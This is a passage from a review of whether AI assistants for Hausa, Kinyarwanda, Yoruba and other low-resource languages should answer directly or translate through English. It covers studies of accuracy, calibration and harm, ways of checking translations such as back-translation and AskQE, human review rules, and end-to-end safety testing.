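Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the raters agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.70 for correctness but 0.22 for harm, even though the raters gave 82.8% of responses the same harm label. Most responses were harmless, so the raters would have agreed on about 78% by chance.

The two raters disagreed 22 times, nearly always over garbled or evasive Hausa replies to an emergency. One rater counted such a reply as harmful because the patient would not learn that they needed urgent care, and the other did not. On the original labels, 38% of the small models' Hausa answers and 5% of their English ones were harmful. The researchers then wrote a rule for the disputed cases, which lowered the Hausa figure to 25%. Neither rater had clinical qualifications, and a doctor might have classified the replies differently.

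All six models answered directly, so the experiment did not test a pipeline, but the English scores allow a rough estimate of how one would perform. Suppose that the two translations together keep the meaning 90% of the time and that an answer scores 0 when they don't. A pipeline built on the small models would average about 1.4, far above the −0.03 they averaged by answering directly. One built on the frontier model would average about 1.8, close to the 1.75 it scored by answering directly. If mistranslation instead made those answers harmful, so that they scored −1, the frontier pipeline's average would drop to about 1.7.

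### Questions from Rwandan health workers

Larger models also lost little in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,609 questions that 101 community health workers had recorded on their phones. Senior doctors scored the answers to a random sample from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria, including omissions, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. Excluding questions on which the doctors could not agree left 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda.

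In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o averaged 4.53. Meditron-70B, a medical model, produced unusable text in Kinyarwanda. The other four models scored on average 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, but still higher than the Rwandan doctors and nurses who answered the same questions.

The 0.15 figure is approximate. The doctors scored different questions in each language, and an average over 11 criteria can hide a bigger drop in one of them, such as omissions. Raters of these answers also disagreed a good deal, with an average kappa of 0.32 between pairs of human evaluators in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026).

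The questions were also unusually clear. The researchers had trained the health workers to include the patient's age, symptoms and history, nurses had rejected 1,534 incomplete or inaudible recordings, and linguists had corrected the transcripts. Ordinary messages would probably be harder for either design.

The English half of the study resembles a pipeline with perfect inbound translation and no outbound translation, because linguists had checked and corrected the English questions. The team translated the first 2,784 questions with Mbaza and the remaining 2,825 with GPT-4o. The linguists left only 586 (21%) of the Mbaza translations unchanged, compared with 2,711 (96%) of the GPT-4o translations. Some of the edits to Mbaza's output may have been minor, but a pipeline that used Mbaza without linguists could easily have lost more than 0.15 points.

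Direct answers in Kinyarwanda cost $0.0044 each, about a quarter more than the $0.0035 for English ones, because the models split Kinyarwanda words into more tokens. A pipeline would add the cost of two translations to the English price. Rutunda and colleagues suggest that for many uses, the convenience of working directly in Kinyarwanda may outweigh the small loss of quality.

### Tests that compare both designs

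The pivot helps most when a small model answers and a much larger one translates. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, gave Qwen3-4B 125 simple mathematics problems in each of ten languages. They compared its accuracy on the original text with its accuracy on GPT-4.1's English translations.

| Language | Original text | English translation |
|---|---|---|
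| Korean | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| Bengali | 82.9% | 91.2% |
| Telugu | 66.7% | 81.9% |
| Swahili | 32.5% | 84.8% |
| Yoruba | 8.5% | 78.4% |
| Zulu | 8.0% | 88.5% |

The model solved 95.7% of the problems in the original English. Translation made almost no difference in Korean but a very large difference in Yoruba and Zulu. Small models often can't produce a usable answer in Yoruba. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models gave valid reasoning and an answer for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones.

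A developer who could pay for GPT-4.1 as a translator could also have used it to solve the problems, perhaps just as well. The answers were also numbers, so they didn't need to be translated back into the user's language.

Akkiraju and colleagues found the opposite effect on Telugu quiz questions, with a strong answering model and a weaker translator. The two experiments suggest that inbound translation helps when the translator interprets the language more accurately than the answering model, and hurts when it is less accurate.

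A system can also choose whether to translate each question or answer it directly. Kang and Kim trained Qwen3-4B to request a translation only when it was likely to help. Across four mathematics and science tests, the model requested translations for 20.3% of questions and scored 54.4% on average. It had averaged 44.9% without translation and 55.4% when the researchers translated every question. The trained model requested translations mostly for questions in low-resource languages, including Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in its training data.

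Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, tested a different compromise, selective pre-translation, which translates only some parts of a prompt into English. They divided each prompt into an instruction, the text to work on, worked examples and the requested output, and tried up to 24 combinations of English and the original language. The tests covered 35 languages and four tasks, and used Google Translate. The table gives some results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Each task has its own measure, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

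| Task and language | All in the original language | All in English | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer in a passage, Hindi | 62 | 29 | 82 |
| Finding an answer in a passage, Telugu | 17 | 15 | 53 |
| Finding names in a text, Hausa | 43 | 46 | 70 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another, Swahili | 46 | 57 | 73 |
| Summarising a news article, Uzbek | 10 | 13 | 16 |

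Full translation did worst on the Hindi passages, where the correct answer was a phrase from the original text. The researchers had to translate the model's English answer back into Hindi before scoring it, so a correct answer could lose marks for using different words. The models usually did better on tasks like this when the passage stayed in a low-resource language. Full translation beat direct answering on judging Swahili sentences, where the answer is a simple label.

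Mondshine and colleagues found that selective pre-translation consistently beat both alternatives, but their comparison favoured it. They reported the best of up to 24 combinations for each language, and with 250 test examples, the best of many will look good partly by luck. A developer has to choose one combination in advance. The study also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old.

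Translation raised the fact-checking scores of two small models, but the scores are hard to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested the models on 190 claims in each language, with articles as evidence. GPT-4o-mini produced the translated versions.

| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |
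| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |

Most of the claims were false and none had the label "supported", so the percentages largely reflect how often a model answered "refuted". A model that always answered "refuted" would have scored very well. The models could also answer that there was not enough evidence, so translation may have made Llama better at checking facts, or only less likely to give that answer. Two other models scored the explanations, and those scores also mostly rose after translation, though by much less than accuracy did.

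Translation also helps little when a model lacks the relevant knowledge in every language. In *MultiNRC* (2025), a set of questions that native speakers wrote in their own languages, translating mathematics questions into English helped, but translating questions about local culture made almost no difference on average. Many questions in other tests were first written in English, which gives the pivot an advantage it may not have with a real question from a Hausa speaker.

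### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A wrong answer does less harm if the system can tell that the answer is probably wrong and hedge or decline to give it. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages. When the models reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, the estimates became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages closed.

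The models benefited from working in English but did not need the question in English, so this result supports one half of the pivot design but gives no reason to add an inbound translator. Alfarano and colleagues conclude that models mostly understand low-resource languages but are weak at writing them.

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) concludes nearly the opposite, that most of the gap comes from failures to understand the question. The two results may be compatible. Models like Qwen3 already reason mainly in English, so difficulty in writing Yoruba can't explain why Qwen3-4B solved only 8.5% of the Yoruba mathematics problems. Once a model reasons in English, its remaining mistakes are more likely to come from misreading the question. The experiments also measured different things, since a model can answer poorly and still give low confidence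 to its wrong answers.

English text can also raise accuracy while making confidence less reliable. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy with expected calibration error. They sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\big|$$

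where $S_b$ is a group of answers, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers and gets 60% of them right, the gap for that group is 20 points. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results for the lowest-resource languages in the test, Urdu and Yoruba.

| Text given to the model | Reading test: accuracy | Reading test: ECE | Knowledge test: accuracy | Knowledge test: ECE |
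|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | 46.0% | 9.4 | 28.6% | 12.8 |
| English | 85.4% | 6.5 | 35.9% | 18.2 |
| Both | 81.7% | 9.3 | 44.6% | 17.6 |

English text improved accuracy on both tests. It also improved calibration on the reading test, but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy on the knowledge test. Giving the model both versions, as the ASHABot team tried, produced the best accuracy on one test and the second best on the other.

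Switching to English did not improve Llama 3.1 8B's score on the reading test, which was 44.6% before and 44.3% after. This is odd, because the smaller Qwen model got 85.4% right with English text. The result may reflect a fault in the set-up rather than a real difference between the models.

The confidence in these calculations is the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option. Users see only the wording of the answer, which may not express the model's doubt. Kang and Kim found that when models misunderstood a question and answered wrongly, they often expressed doubt about the question's meaning while reasoning but gave a confident final answer. Direct answering can therefore lose a hedge even without any translation.

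### Translation inside the model

A model that answers directly, without external translators, may still translate internally. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model first solves a task in a form that depends little on the language of the answer, then converts the result into that language. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. On this hypothesis, the middle layers find the answer, the last few layers translate it, and many bad answers in low-resource languages come from those last layers.

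The researchers tested this on single words:

1. They gave two models, Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a word in Spanish, Hindi or Telugu and asked for a translation into one of 36 languages.
2. They used a technique called the logit lens to see which word each layer would have produced if processing had stopped there.
3. If a layer before the last produced a word with the right meaning in any language except the source language, they counted the task as solved.
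4. If the model had solved the task but its final word was wrong, they counted a translation failure.

The logit lens applies the model's last step early. If $h_i(x)$ is the model's internal state at layer $i$ for the input $x$, the probabilities of possible next tokens at that layer are

$$p_i(\cdot \mid x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_u \cdot \text{norm}(h_i(x))\big)$$

where norm rescales the state, $W_u$ converts it into a score for each token and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model has to translate the Hindi word for "fever" into Marathi. If a middle layer produces "fever" in English and the last layer produces the wrong Marathi word, the model found the meaning but failed to express it.

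Translation failures made up more than half of all failures for 65% of the language pairs in Aya and 78% in Llama. For Spanish to Marathi, they made up 91.1% of Llama's failures. In the middle layers, English accounted for 30.7% of the correct words in Aya and 48.5% in Llama, and most of the rest were in other high-resource languages, so these layers weren't neutral between languages.

The model can also fail to identify the original word's meaning, and a better outbound step can't fix that. When the original word was in Telugu, Aya's middle layers found the right meaning only 25.3% of the time on average. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, tested on four language pairs, produced more correct final words than the small version, but translation still caused a large share of its failures.

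These figures may overstate the problem. The model's intermediate layers were counted as successful if the correct word appeared in any of several layers and any of dozens of languages, while the final output had to be correct in one language. Tests on single words also can't show what happens to a sentence such as "Don't take this if you are pregnant". Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may behave differently.

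If the hypothesis does hold for longer answers, direct answering has much the same structure as the pipeline for the pregnant woman:

$$p_{\text{direct}} = p_{\text{read}} \times p_{\text{solve}} \times p_{\text{write}}$$

Each probability here assumes the previous step succeeded. The choice would then be between translating inside the answering model and translating with separate software, rather than between one step and three. A small model that finds the right answer but writes poor Marathi could still be useful with a good outbound translator.

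### Which design suits which language, model and task

For languages with a lot of digital text, such as Korean, inbound translation barely changed accuracy in Kang and Kim's test, so accuracy alone would hardly justify the extra steps. For Yoruba, Zulu and Hausa, small models do so badly on their own that even a mediocre translator may help. But the amount of digital text is only a rough guide. *Translate-R1* (2026) notes that a model can do better in a very low-resource language than in one with more text if the low-resource language shares its script or vocabulary with a major language.

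For languages with almost no digital text, there may be no good option. *BYOL* (2026) recommends translation for them because there is too little text to adapt a language model directly. But translation systems also perform poorly on such languages. Bansal and colleagues found that Gemini translated the Nigerian Fulfulde for "are you having any shortness of breath?" as "Is it okay if your breath runs out?"

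Model size seems to matter at least as much as language. The large models in the Hausa and Rwandan studies lost little by answering directly, so a pipeline built on one of them needs very accurate translation just to match its direct answers. The pivot could help small models much more, but people often choose them because they work without an internet connection. A rural clinic without a connection can't use GPT-4.1 as a translator. It would need a small translator that runs locally, and the experiments with GPT-4.1 don't show how well that would work.

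Translation into English helps most with mathematics and other reasoning that doesn't depend on local knowledge. It can make answers worse when the answer is an exact phrase in a local document, and it adds little to questions about local culture. Translating only the question was one of the weakest designs that Ranaldi and colleagues tested for pipelines that also have to search.

There is very little evidence about legal advice. In one example, Oppong and colleagues asked the model AfriqueQwen whether a business could sue a competitor for defaming it online. The English answer began by explaining what counts as defamation, while the Hausa answer began by saying that professional advisers could help protect the business. A pipeline would have started with the fuller English answer, but the example doesn't show whether translation into Hausa would have preserved the explanation.

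Most of these experiments measure accuracy and leave out at least one thing that matters to the user:

| Study | Designs tested | Measures besides accuracy | Translates a full answer back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and colleagues | Direct only | Harm, hedging, refusals | No |
| Rutunda and colleagues | Direct, and English questions corrected by linguists | Omissions, possible harm, local context | No |
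| Kang and Kim | Both, inbound only | Doubt about the question's meaning | No |
| Mondshine and colleagues | Both, and mixtures | None | Only short outputs, such as summaries |
| Shah | Both, inbound only | Quality of explanations | No |
| Mitra and Agrawal | Both, inbound only | Calibration | No |
| Alfarano and colleagues | Direct, with reasoning in different languages | Uncertainty estimates | No |

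None of the tests that compare the two designs counts refusals or checks whether caveats are preserved. A model could get full marks on a multiple-choice test for choosing the right malaria drug without mentioning pregnancy. The tests by Kang and Kim and by Mitra and Agrawal score only a number or a chosen option, so their results reflect the benefit of translating the question well but not mistakes in translating the answer back. They probably overstate how well the pivot works for a patient who needs several sentences of advice in Hausa.

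## How failures are detected and prevented

A charity that answers mothers in Hausa may have nobody on staff who can read the replies before they go out. Software can check the translation without a human reference translation, and developers can redesign the pipeline to rely less on the translator. Every option misses some errors or blocks some good answers.

### Back-translation

A common check translates the outgoing answer back into English and compares the result with the English original. If the two differ, either translation may be at fault. In these invented examples, the second column gives the literal meaning of the Hausa.

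| English answer | Hausa answer | Back-translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You may feel under the weather." | "You may feel below the weather." | "You may feel under the weather." | Hidden error |
| "You must finish the tablets." | "You should finish the tablets." | "You must finish the tablets." | Hidden error |
| "Take it after meals." | "Take it after meals." | "Take it before meals." | False alarm |
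| "Do not take it if pregnant." | "Take it if pregnant." | "Take it if pregnant." | Error caught |

In the first row, both translators work word for word, so nonsense in Hausa returns as perfect English. Oksanen (2026) recounts in *INVAR-Agri* that researchers saw this years ago with the idiom "tit for tat". In the second row, the translator working back into English writes typical English instructions instead of translating the Hausa. The third row shows a false alarm. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) warns that automatic filters reduce such noise but don't remove it, and that culturally specific text may be harder to translate back than forward.

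In *AskQE*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) measured how many errors disappear in back-translation. They planted errors in COVID-19 texts in five languages, translated the texts back into English with Google Translate, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each error was still identifiable. GPT-4 rated as identifiable 87.8% of the errors that added false information, 86.6% of omissions and 90.2% of reversed or altered meanings. The lowest rate was 82.8%, for omissions in Tagalog.

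A back-translator can get worse at exposing translation errors while its quality scores improve. Oksanen planted 5,332 errors in farm machinery manuals in 24 mostly European languages. A small open model translated the manuals back into English before and after extra training on other manuals from the same manufacturer. The training raised its COMET score from 80.0 to 84.9. But before the training, 94% of weakened obligations, such as "should" in place of "must", remained visible in the English, and afterward only 30% did. For removed negations, the share fell from 85% to 66%.

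The trained model had learned to use "must", the usual wording in English manuals. When an Estonian sentence about collecting used oil contained a planted "should", the model translated it back as "must", which hid the error. The effect was strongest in text that resembled the training manuals, but it also appeared in new text. A clinic that trained a back-translator on its own leaflets could have the same problem. A large general model might also replace a wrong dose with the usual one, though the experiment didn't test that.

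### Quality estimation

A quality estimation model takes the English answer and its translation and returns a score. Like COMET, it is trained on human ratings of whole translations.

Suppose the answer is "This spray will probably kill the worms" and the translation omits "probably". The translation is fluent and has the right spray, pest and effect, so a rater might give it nearly full marks. A model trained on such ratings will do the same, which may be why COMET-Kiwi scores were almost unrelated to changes in confidence in the CONFI-Lingual experiment. Oksanen cites a test in which a strong quality estimation model missed even removed negations.

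Automatic scores also work best when translation quality varies widely. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared these scores with expert ratings of English translations of Galen, the Greek physician. The scores and ratings were significantly correlated only for a text whose translations ranged widely in quality. Critical errors clustered around rare technical terms, so the study suggests using word frequency to choose passages for expert review. A pipeline could similarly flag passages that contain the names of unusual medicines.

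An alternative is to train a model to detect only critical errors. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) argues for this approach because ordinary metrics don't capture distortions of important meaning. But the task is hard. In a 2021 competition, the best detector for English-to-German translations achieved a Matthews correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

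Oksanen also trained the small model to read an English instruction and its translation together and report any difference. After training, the model detected 90% of planted errors other than removed conditions, up from 22%, and 96% of weakened obligations. Training needed only correct translations and copies with planted errors, with no human labels, so a developer with enough translated Hausa leaflets could try the same method.

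The trained checker was much less useful on real translations. It flagged 20 of 500 unaltered Finnish passages, but only one of the 20 contained a real difference. Ten of the false alarms occurred because it treated *tulee*, a normal Finnish way to express an obligation, as "should".

It also missed every change from "Nm", a unit of torque, to "N". A simple rule that compared numbers and units caught every planted error of that kind, but it also flagged 38% of harmless changes, such as a different thousands separator. For medical answers, such a rule would be an easy way to catch a changed dose if the developer adapted it to how people write numbers in each language.

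### Checking with questions

AskQE tests whether the translation gives the same answers as the English. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the facts in an English sentence, and a classifier removes any that the sentence doesn't support.
2. A language model, Llama 3 (70B), writes questions about the remaining facts, usually three or four per sentence.
3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
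4. Llama answers each question twice, once from the original sentence and once from the back-translation.
5. Software compares each pair of answers, for example by counting shared words, and averages the results.

With $N$ questions, the score is

$$\text{AskQE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(a_i^{\text{source}},\ a_i^{\text{back}}\big)$$

where $D$ is the similarity of the two answers to question $i$, from 0 to 1 if it measures shared words.

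Take the invented instruction "Take one tablet twice a day, but not if you are pregnant", and suppose the translation loses the "not".

| Question | Answer from the English | Answer from the back-translation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should you take at a time? | One | One | 1 |
| How often should you take them? | Twice a day | Twice a day | 1 |
| Who should not take them? | Pregnant women | Nobody | 0 |

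The score is 0.67, but the third row is more useful because it tells an English-speaking reviewer exactly what went wrong.

In tests with planted errors, reversed or altered meanings lowered the average score to 0.48, and omissions lowered it to 0.75. Translations with added false information scored 0.81, almost the same as those with harmless additions. This is probably because the questions come from the English sentence, so they don't cover information that appears only in the translation. If the translator adds "and children" to a list of people who can take a medicine, the answers to the questions stay the same.

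Changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", also scored 0.81. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that AskQE has difficulty with these changes, which they class as minor errors. But changing "may help" to "will help" is also a change of intensity, and it can matter a great deal to a patient. A developer could add a fixed question such as "How certain is this?", though the researchers did not test one.

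The AskQE paper also tested the method on real translation errors in biomedical texts, using it to accept or reject each translation. AskQE agreed with the human decision 75.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the quality estimation model xCOMET. It seems to have agreed so often mainly because most translations were acceptable and it accepted nearly everything. The paper's error counts imply that it accepted the translations containing 2,102 of the 2,126 major errors and 138 of the 141 critical ones. The average scores were also close, at 0.74 for translations with only trivial errors and 0.69 for those with a critical one.

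None of the languages tested was a low-resource African language, and AskQE misses every error that back-translation hides. It is also slow, because fact extraction and the remaining steps took about six seconds per sentence on a set of 971 sentences, even with eight graphics processors. Ki and colleagues suggest running it only on translations that first get a low quality estimation score. That would save time, but AskQE would never check the errors that the first score missed.

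### What people do with these checks

A check helps only if the person reading it makes a better decision. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people wrote English messages to be translated into Czech and Estonian. Seeing a back-translation made the writers more confident but didn't improve the translations.

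In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give a patient Google Translate's Chinese version of a discharge instruction. The physicians judged 28 sentences first without help, and then with either a back-translation or a quality estimation label. Three bilingual physicians had already rated the accuracy and clinical risk of each translation.

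The labels improved the physicians' decisions overall, on a measure that adds their confidence when they are right and subtracts it when they are wrong. Back-translation did not, but it exposed dangerous errors better. For a mistranslation of "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", 91% of physicians with a back-translation made the right decision, compared with 37% of those with a label. Neither method worked well for a warning to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin: 31% were right with a back-translation and 23% with a label.

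In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish to judge whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the translations were safe. Participants decided first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Correct decisions with feedback | Changed from right to wrong |
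|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of AskQE questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

The question table did best, though its lead over back-translation was not statistically significant. AskQE therefore seems more promising as an aid to human reviewers than as an automatic filter. But participants were generally better at approving good translations than at spotting bad ones, and the errors were planted.

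In both experiments, an English speaker decided whether to pass on a translation. In a pipeline, the answer goes straight to someone who may read only Hausa and so can't use an English back-translation. Ki and colleagues say these readers would need different feedback, such as explanations in their own language, but leave testing it to future work.

### Safeguards built into the pipeline

Other safeguards change what the pipeline does. The evidence for them is thin, and most of it comes from outside pivot-translation pipelines.

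| Safeguard | What people have tried or tested | What is still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the original and the English question | Guard models on one version at a time | Combining both results |
| Ask the user to confirm the question | ASHABot sends transcripts to health workers | Measuring how many errors users catch |
| Store warnings as fixed, human-translated text | Fixed-phrase translators and prepared answers | Inserting fixed warnings into generated answers |
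| Withhold low-scoring answers | How well scores identify bad translations | Measuring what happens to people who get no answer |
| Pass the question to a person | Expert review at an Indian eye hospital | Choosing which Hausa or Pashto answers need it |

A pipeline can run a guard model on both the original question and its English translation. Suppose the model catches 50% of harmful requests in Hausa and 80% in English translation, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless questions in each. If the mistakes are independent, blocking any question flagged in either language catches 90% of the harmful requests but also blocks 9.75% of the harmless ones. A less strict rule would treat disagreement between the two checks as a possible translation error. If only the English version of the question about ticks on a neighbour's cattle is flagged, the assistant could ask the farmer to rephrase it instead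 of refusing.

Users can't confirm that their question was translated correctly into English if they can't read English. In a museum experiment reported in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, 452 visitors used English translations of Spanish messages to choose between two pictures. Visitors who knew no Spanish missed even clumsy English that other English speakers had spotted. After each choice, visitors learned whether they were right, and seeing the consequences of an error led some to reconsider using the tool. Someone asking about a medicine may not get that feedback.

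A transcript in the user's own language is easier to check, and the assistant could play it aloud for people who can't read. But a correct transcript doesn't guarantee a correct translation. If the assistant translates its English question back into Telugu for the mother to confirm, it could turn a mistaken "eczema" back into "ringworm", and she would approve it. Asking "Is it caused by a fungus?" wouldn't help a parent who doesn't know. A picture or a short description of the symptoms might work better.

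**Fixed warnings.** A service can remove its most important sentences from machine translation altogether:

1. Clinicians write a set of warnings and referrals, and human translators translate and record them.
2. The language model attaches a code for a warning, such as "pregnancy", instead of writing the warning itself.
3. The outbound translator handles the rest of the answer, and software inserts the approved Hausa warning.

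The Luganda chatbot's prepared answers provide some precedent. So do the fixed-phrase translators used in emergency medicine, which offer only sentences that people have translated in advance. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study by Spechbach, Gerlach and colleagues that compared one of these translators with another method. However, a conversation tool differs from a warning inside a generated answer.

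Preparing the fixed text can take little work if a machine writes the first draft. Experts reviewing the medical items in *HealMed* changed 4.8% of the words on average across eight languages, from 1.0% in Spanish to 12.1% in German, though some of the German changes only fixed formatting. But fixed text can't help if the model attaches the wrong code or none. The machine-translated part of the answer could also contradict the warning, and an emergency number still has to match the user's country.

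### The cost of withholding an answer

The results for the 28 discharge sentences show what a cut-off would do. A translation counts as "harmful" here if the bilingual physicians rated its clinical risk as moderate, high or life-threatening.

| Quality estimation label | Accurate translations | Inaccurate translations | Harmful translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the English | 10 | 4 | 2 |
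| Most of the meaning | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Only some of the meaning | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A service that withheld only the lowest group would still send seven of the nine harmful translations. If it withheld the lowest two groups, it would send only two harmful translations, but it would also withhold five of the 15 accurate ones. Mehandru and colleagues deliberately chose error-prone sentences, so a real service would probably have a smaller share of harmful translations.

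The right cut-off depends on what the user can do without the answer. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is harmful, $h$ the harm it would do and $b$ the benefit of a good answer, both compared with no answer. If every answer is either good or harmful, sending it is better on average when

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,h, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{b}{b+h}$$

Suppose that for someone near a clinic, a harmful answer does nine times as much harm as a good answer does good. The service should then send only answers with less than a 10% chance of being harmful. For someone who can't reach a clinic, a good answer might be worth three times as much, which raises the limit to 25%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to estimate for a drug dose or a legal deadline.

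Translations into low-resource languages tend to score lower, so a single cut-off score for all languages would probably withhold the most answers from people with the fewest alternatives. A very strict standard could withhold most answers. For example, only 43% of the machine translations of a previously untranslated work by Galen on medicines were free of critical errors.

People rely on bad translations partly because they lack alternatives, according to *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*. Someone who gets no answer from a careful service may turn to a less careful one. Before withholding an answer, the service could try a second translator or shorter sentences, or send only a fixed warning and a helpline number.

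### Passing the question to a person

Human reviewers can check only a small share of answers, so the service has to choose which ones. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this kind of selection on 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The set contained more risky passages than a normal sample would. If experts reviewed the 600 translations with the worst back-translation scores, they would see 139 of the roughly 207 major errors, or 67.1%.

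A score that depended mainly on how novel the Pali passage was did slightly better, at 71.0%, and adding back-translation raised the figure only to 72.5%. The two methods mostly caught the same errors. The result is encouraging for low-resource languages, because unusual wording may be easier to detect than a bad translation. Even so, about three errors in ten would reach the reader, and the experts would spend three-quarters of their time on passages without a major error.

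The reviewer also has to know the language. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, one clinician asked for spot checks and a fallback plan, and another wanted a Nepali interpreter to confirm that the AI had translated correctly. A charity with a Hausa-speaking nurse on call at all hours might not need the pipeline for urgent questions. Most services will have a reviewer available only some of the time, so a user who reports chest pain should immediately receive a fixed message to seek emergency care instead of waiting for a reviewer.

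### Human review as a legal duty

In the United States, a health rule published in May 2024, 45 CFR 92.201, requires some organisations to have a qualified human translator review machine translations. In the version on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, this applies when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source text is complex, non-literal or technical.

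The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It covers health programmes that receive federal money, Medicare, the public insurance marketplaces and the health plans sold there (National Health Law Program, 2024). The ban on discrimination includes unintentional discrimination, so a covered organisation can break the law without meaning to (National Health Law Program, 2025). Language help must also be free, accurate and timely, according to a letter from the US health department, HHS.

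The rule was written for documents, and its application to chatbots is uncertain. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* says that the wider framework neither clearly includes nor excludes AI. *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, reports that critical documents must be reviewed "as soon as practicable". If that allowed a hospital to send a chatbot's answer before reviewing it, a patient could take the wrong dose before the error was caught. A hospital could avoid this problem by using fixed text that a translator has already reviewed, or by limiting the chatbot to topics like opening hours.

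The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 16 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), though it could have changed since. It doesn't apply to a charity in Malawi that receives no US health funding.

The closest parallel elsewhere is in the rules for product manuals. European Union law requires machinery instructions to be in an official language of the country of sale. The international standard IEC/IEEE 82079-1 recommends that competent translators who know the product review translated instructions. Oksanen notes that neither the law nor the standard mentions machine translation, and the standard only recommends review, whereas the American rule creates a duty.

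### Testing the whole chain

Even if every part of a pipeline passes its own test, the user may still get a dangerous answer. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes testing a voice assistant from what the patient says to what the patient understands and does. The proposal has six parts:

- recognising the clinically important words in speech
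- preserving the intended meaning
- fitting the advice to local care
- recognising danger and passing the patient to a person who can realistically help
- making sure the patient understands the spoken answer and can act on it
- overseeing the whole system

Before the test, the developers state what the assistant is for, and clinicians decide which failures are critical. Each part of the test has its own pass mark, so a good result in one can't compensate for a failure in another. An assistant that scores 99% in five parts and 70% at recognising danger fails, even though its average is about 94%.

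Hussein illustrates this with a hypothetical assistant that performs well on average but misses a warning sign in a Somali speaker recovering from an operation. That failure could be enough to stop its launch. In a pivot-translation pipeline, the testers would also need to save the transcript, the English question, the retrieved passages, the English answer and the Somali reply. If a patient mentioned pus coming from the wound and the assistant gave routine advice about washing, these records would show whether the speech recogniser, a translator or the language model had lost that detail.

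Hussein describes the framework as an untested conceptual proposal and does not suggest universal pass marks. Testing it properly would take a lot of data, because even if an assistant catches the danger in all of $n$ independent test cases, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of warning signs, testers would need about 300 Somali cases without a miss. The cases should include women, children and older people, since one of the clinicians interviewed about AI language services worried that developers had tested earlier dictation systems mostly on men's voices.
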